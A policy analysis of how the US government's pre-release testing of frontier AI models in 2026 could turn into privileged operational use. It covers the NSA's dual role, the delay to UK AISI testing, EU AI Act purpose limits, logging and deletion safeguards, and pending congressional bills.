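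In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its own programme for cyber defenders. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that both lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, and an official denied that it approved companies' releases. The order says that developers and officials will "collaborate" to select partners, which could fit either account. But Hurel writes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded," and a company that had just seen the government shut down a rival's product might not feel free to refuse.

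Approving a bank for Mythos 5 gives officials influence over who can find and fix their own security weaknesses before attackers do, though it gives the government no hacking ability of its own. A president who wanted to escape democratic checks could withhold approval from opposition-led states, critical newspapers or the legislature while agencies under his control used the same model. None of these reports suggests that officials chose partners for political reasons, but they also do not give the selection criteria, so favouritism would be hard for outsiders to detect.

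Of the six features, only the lead over others clearly changed, because approved organisations were ahead of everyone else. Government testing does not seem to have caused the restrictions. The Amazon researchers' report prompted the export controls, and the order's testing framework was still unfinished when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6.

The advantage for those on the list may also have been small. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cited two security evaluations in which Chinese models had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity, which would mean the restrictions mostly inconvenienced American customers. Hurel thinks the gap had narrowed sharply, but that the best closed models were still better at the hardest work of exploiting flaws. In that case, access to the restricted models still gave approved organisations a real advantage, at least for a while.

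### The dispute over British testing

In September the administration extended its control to another government's testers. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic refused to let AISI test the model before its release on 1 September, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment.

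Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the Office of the National Cyber Director had made the request. One senior official in the administration explained that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, adding that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested Mythos 5 only months earlier, so either American agencies had reviewed that model first or the policy was newer than the official implied.

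There is a reasonable case for this. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous in anyone's hands, and each additional recipient is another place where a spy could steal access or findings. A country might sensibly fix its own networks first. But this is an argument for a defensive head start, and measuring a model does not secure a network unless somebody uses the model, or what it finds, to make repairs. The official was therefore using the benefits of early operational use to justify priority in testing.

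The request increased the US government's lead over an ally. It also removed the leading government tester that does not answer to the American president, and with it an independent set of results. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a testing arrangement itself making access more exclusive, because the rule that America must test first kept AISI out. None of the reports describes an American agency using Mythos 5.1 for its own work during the delay.

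On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The Straits Times carried a Reuters account of that report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the *Telegraph* is right, the exclusion lasted weeks. It both began and ended through private conversations between officials, and no published rule prevents another exclusion.

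Hurel had criticised this way of making decisions in June, before the dispute over AISI. She accepts that frontier models matter to national security and that governments may have good reasons to examine them, but she objects that "a narrow few" increasingly decide who can use the models, on terms nobody else can see. She contrasts the executive order with the European Union's AI Act, a published law that lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose models. She suggests that governments could publish at least part of their criteria for reviewing a model and for trusting a partner, even if some details must stay classified.

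The American civilian testers have also moved closer to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) were informally reporting to a White House office after a recent request to do so. The formal change is small because the Commerce Department already answers to the president, but staff who report directly to the White House lose some of the protection of a department whose own secretary and lawyers can slow down an improper request.

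## Which rules could keep testing access from becoming operational use?

### Separating the testers from the users

One safeguard could be giving unreleased models only to testers with no operations of their own. Executive Order 14409 does almost the opposite, since the NSA both judges the models and hacks foreign networks. Mingyan (Iris) Liu raises a related objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

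Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, which work for federal agencies under long-term agreements, as outside assessors. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on AI developers for money. Outside assessment would take extra time and resources, but Liu considers this manageable.

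This would make a mistaken or politically convenient designation harder, but it would do little to prevent misuse. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the NSA could still run the model. The assessors would also be closer to the government than to the industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, every such centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. Liu's candidates are supported by the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new civilian centre that would evaluate models for the Commerce Department. That centre would take longer to set up, and Commerce also answers to the president.

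Liu also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital or newspaper that officials had turned down could point to the criteria. Officials could still interpret them selectively, but favouritism would be easier to spot, and publishing the criteria would cost little.

The main argument for keeping the NSA in charge, which has some merit, is that good tests need its expertise and secrets. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, whereas the NSA presumably knows of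 some already.

But the NSA could supply the targets and let a civilian agency run the model. NSA specialists helped assess o1 in 2024 by reading transcripts. This arrangement would expose the NSA's secrets to more people. It would also leave a large gap, because it covers only models provided for testing, whereas the NSA apparently got Mythos Preview as a trusted partner.

### Limiting the purpose

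A purpose limit lets officials use a model only for the reason they received it. The US order comes close to setting such a limit but doesn't. It requires "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, and these conditions mainly protect the developer against leaks and theft. An NSA team might meet all four conditions while using a model to hack a foreign ministry, as long as it kept the model secure.

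Any limit on "use" may be in the unpublished framework. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that even the range of models the framework covered was unclear. Nextgov/FCW reported that the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies when he spoke about the programme in August.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the company complies with the law when its documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. Under Article 78, authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The duties on companies took effect first. Just Security's *The Governance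 Gap Mythos Exposed*, published in April 2026, gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

These articles reduce the risk that officials will use test access for other work, and the Commission has no foreign hacking service that might want the model. Testing is slower, though, because officials must justify each request. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, so a French or German intelligence service could still make a private deal with a developer.

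Whether testing is compulsory also matters, because a company that can refuse to supply a model can demand limits on its use, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. If the company must hand the model over, it depends on the limits in the law. Europe has paired compulsory access with a stated purpose. If Congress made American testing compulsory without stating a purpose, companies would lose their bargaining power and have no legal limit on use to replace it.

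### Logs, deletion, computing power and penalties

A purpose limit needs some means of enforcement. The table below compares four.

| Limit | Risk it reduces | Who could evade it | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Secret use for other work | An agency running the model on its own computers | The developer may see classified test questions | Developers can keep them for models on their own servers; no published US rule requires them |
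| Deletion after the test | Use that continues after the test | Anyone who keeps a hidden copy | Testers can't repeat old tests | EU law requires authorities to delete data; the US order does not mention deletion |
| Caps on computing power | Labour-intensive work, such as mass surveillance | An agency with the weights, or one that needs only a single good flaw | Less thorough tests | Common for private testers; absent from the US order |
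| Penalties | Deliberate misuse | Officials whose work is classified | Testers may become too cautious | In force in the EU and proposed in the US, but aimed at companies |

Logs are probably the most useful of these rules, provided that someone outside the agency reads them. Wilson Sonsini writes that the order puts a pre-release copy of a model "in federal government hands". If that means the agency holds the weights, it would be logging its own use. An inspector general or cleared congressional staff could review the logs, which would also keep classified questions away from the developer.

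Private testers already face caps on computing power. According to Axios, they often share a single connection, with limits on how much each can use it, and reach those limits before they can finish a thorough test. A cap low enough to prevent mass surveillance could still allow much larger tests than these, because reading a country's messages takes far more computing power than an evaluation does.

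Penalties have a different weakness, which is that they can miss officials who misuse a model. A company that denies the AI Office access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The FRONTIER Act, one of the American bills discussed below, would fine companies up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan. Neither fine would fall on an official who used a test model to spy on a political opponent. Other laws might punish that official, but only if someone discovered the spying.

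A software flaw found during a test can outlast all four limits, so it needs its own rule. The order's Treasury-led clearinghouse may not provide one because participation is voluntary. Wilson Sonsini also expects the clearinghouse's impact to depend partly on the agencies' own disclosure protocols.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, is an older precedent, although it was not designed for AI. Under it, several agencies decide together whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and police work. The NSA provides the secretariat. A stricter rule would require the government to tell the manufacturer about every flaw found in pre-release tests. Testers could evade this rule by not recording what they found, and the NSA would lose some ways into foreign networks. But the rule would remove much of the lasting advantage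 that a short test can give.

### Spreading access and results

Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take more control of AI whatever its developers want, because the national security risks are real. He argues for dividing that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside organisations.

He worries about gradual drift. Once the NSA sees every model first and has four weeks to think about it, officials will realise that they could intervene. They could delay a release without banning it, simply by running the tests slowly. As more of the evidence becomes classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and nobody outside can check that claim.

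Civilian agencies would keep some of the work open to political oversight. Outside evaluators would weaken the NSA's claim to unique expertise, particularly if they became better at testing than the NSA. Leicht also wants protection for whistleblowers, including those whose work involves both AI companies and the defence industry. He favours an AI incident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a plane crash but does not regulate airlines.

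He wants Congress to act soon, even if the law is less well made, because laws passed in a crisis often give the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Delay does carry that risk, but a hurried bill could also give agencies access to models without limiting what they do with them.

Leicht accepts that none of this is "government-proof under the most adversarial circumstances". A president willing to defy Congress could ignore its committees and pressure the evaluators. The measures would work better against officials who gradually accumulate power without planning to, which he considers the more likely danger.

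The obvious objection is that every additional holder of a model could misuse it or have it stolen. According to Just Security, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch, although Anthropic had limited it to selected organisations. Giving the same model to several agencies, two congressional committees and a dozen testing companies would create many more opportunities for theft and misuse.

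This objection is much stronger against sharing models than against sharing results. A congressional committee asking why the NSA used a thousand times more computing power than its test required needs the logs and someone who can interpret them, but it doesn't need to run Mythos. Sharing results can also be dangerous, because a list of unrepaired flaws is nearly as useful to a thief as the model that found them. But Congress could get a report on how an agency used a model that leaves out the technical details. Independent evaluators do need to use the model, but they could do so on the developer's servers, where it is harder to steal.

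### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. That would give a civilian agency its own legal authority. But the power to block models can also make access more exclusive. If officials blocked a model's release while the NSA kept using its copy, the government would have an indefinite lead.

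The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would distinguish testing from use, though only for companies. A developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to someone for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, so a developer could give an agency a model to test without publishing the report required for a deployment. If the agency's main purpose became espionage, the exemption might no longer apply, but the word "primary" leaves room for some operational use alongside testing.

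The same text defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A bloodless power grab would not fit that definition, which also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". That exclusion is understandable, since Congress would not want a company's safety plan to restrict a lawful military operation, but it also means that companies need not plan for officials who use a model in legal but undemocratic ways.

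The bill does spread information beyond the federal government. State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports, and licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers. These organisations would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would grant and revoke their licences. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer, it now sets no binding federal safety standards.

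Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, which would make testing harder to avoid and give officials more influence over its timing. Earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised less intrusive proposals for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

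Transformer reports that the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Of the three arrangements, this is the most promising for preventing misuse, because the model could stay on the developer's computers, where the developer could log what the evaluators did. This protection would be much weaker if the evaluators could also take a copy away. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

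It is unclear whether the MONITOR or SAFE AI proposals would restrict what agencies may do with the models they receive. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking for comments on its text in November and could therefore add limits on what the models may be used for, a duty to delete them, and penalties for officials.

### Auditors hired by the companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, adds outside auditors as another kind of examiner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire these auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January.

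Unlike the NSA, an auditing firm does not hack foreign networks or work for the president, so giving it access carries little risk of an executive power grab. But it may be too lenient with the companies that hire it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises outside assessments of AI for still relying on firms chosen by the developers. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary.

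In a markup of OpenAI's plan for certified private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers do depend less on the companies' money, but they have their own conflict of interest if their colleagues want to use the model. Auditors could help by checking which agencies received a model and on what terms. However, a company's auditor would have no way to see what the NSA did with a copy on its own classified computers.
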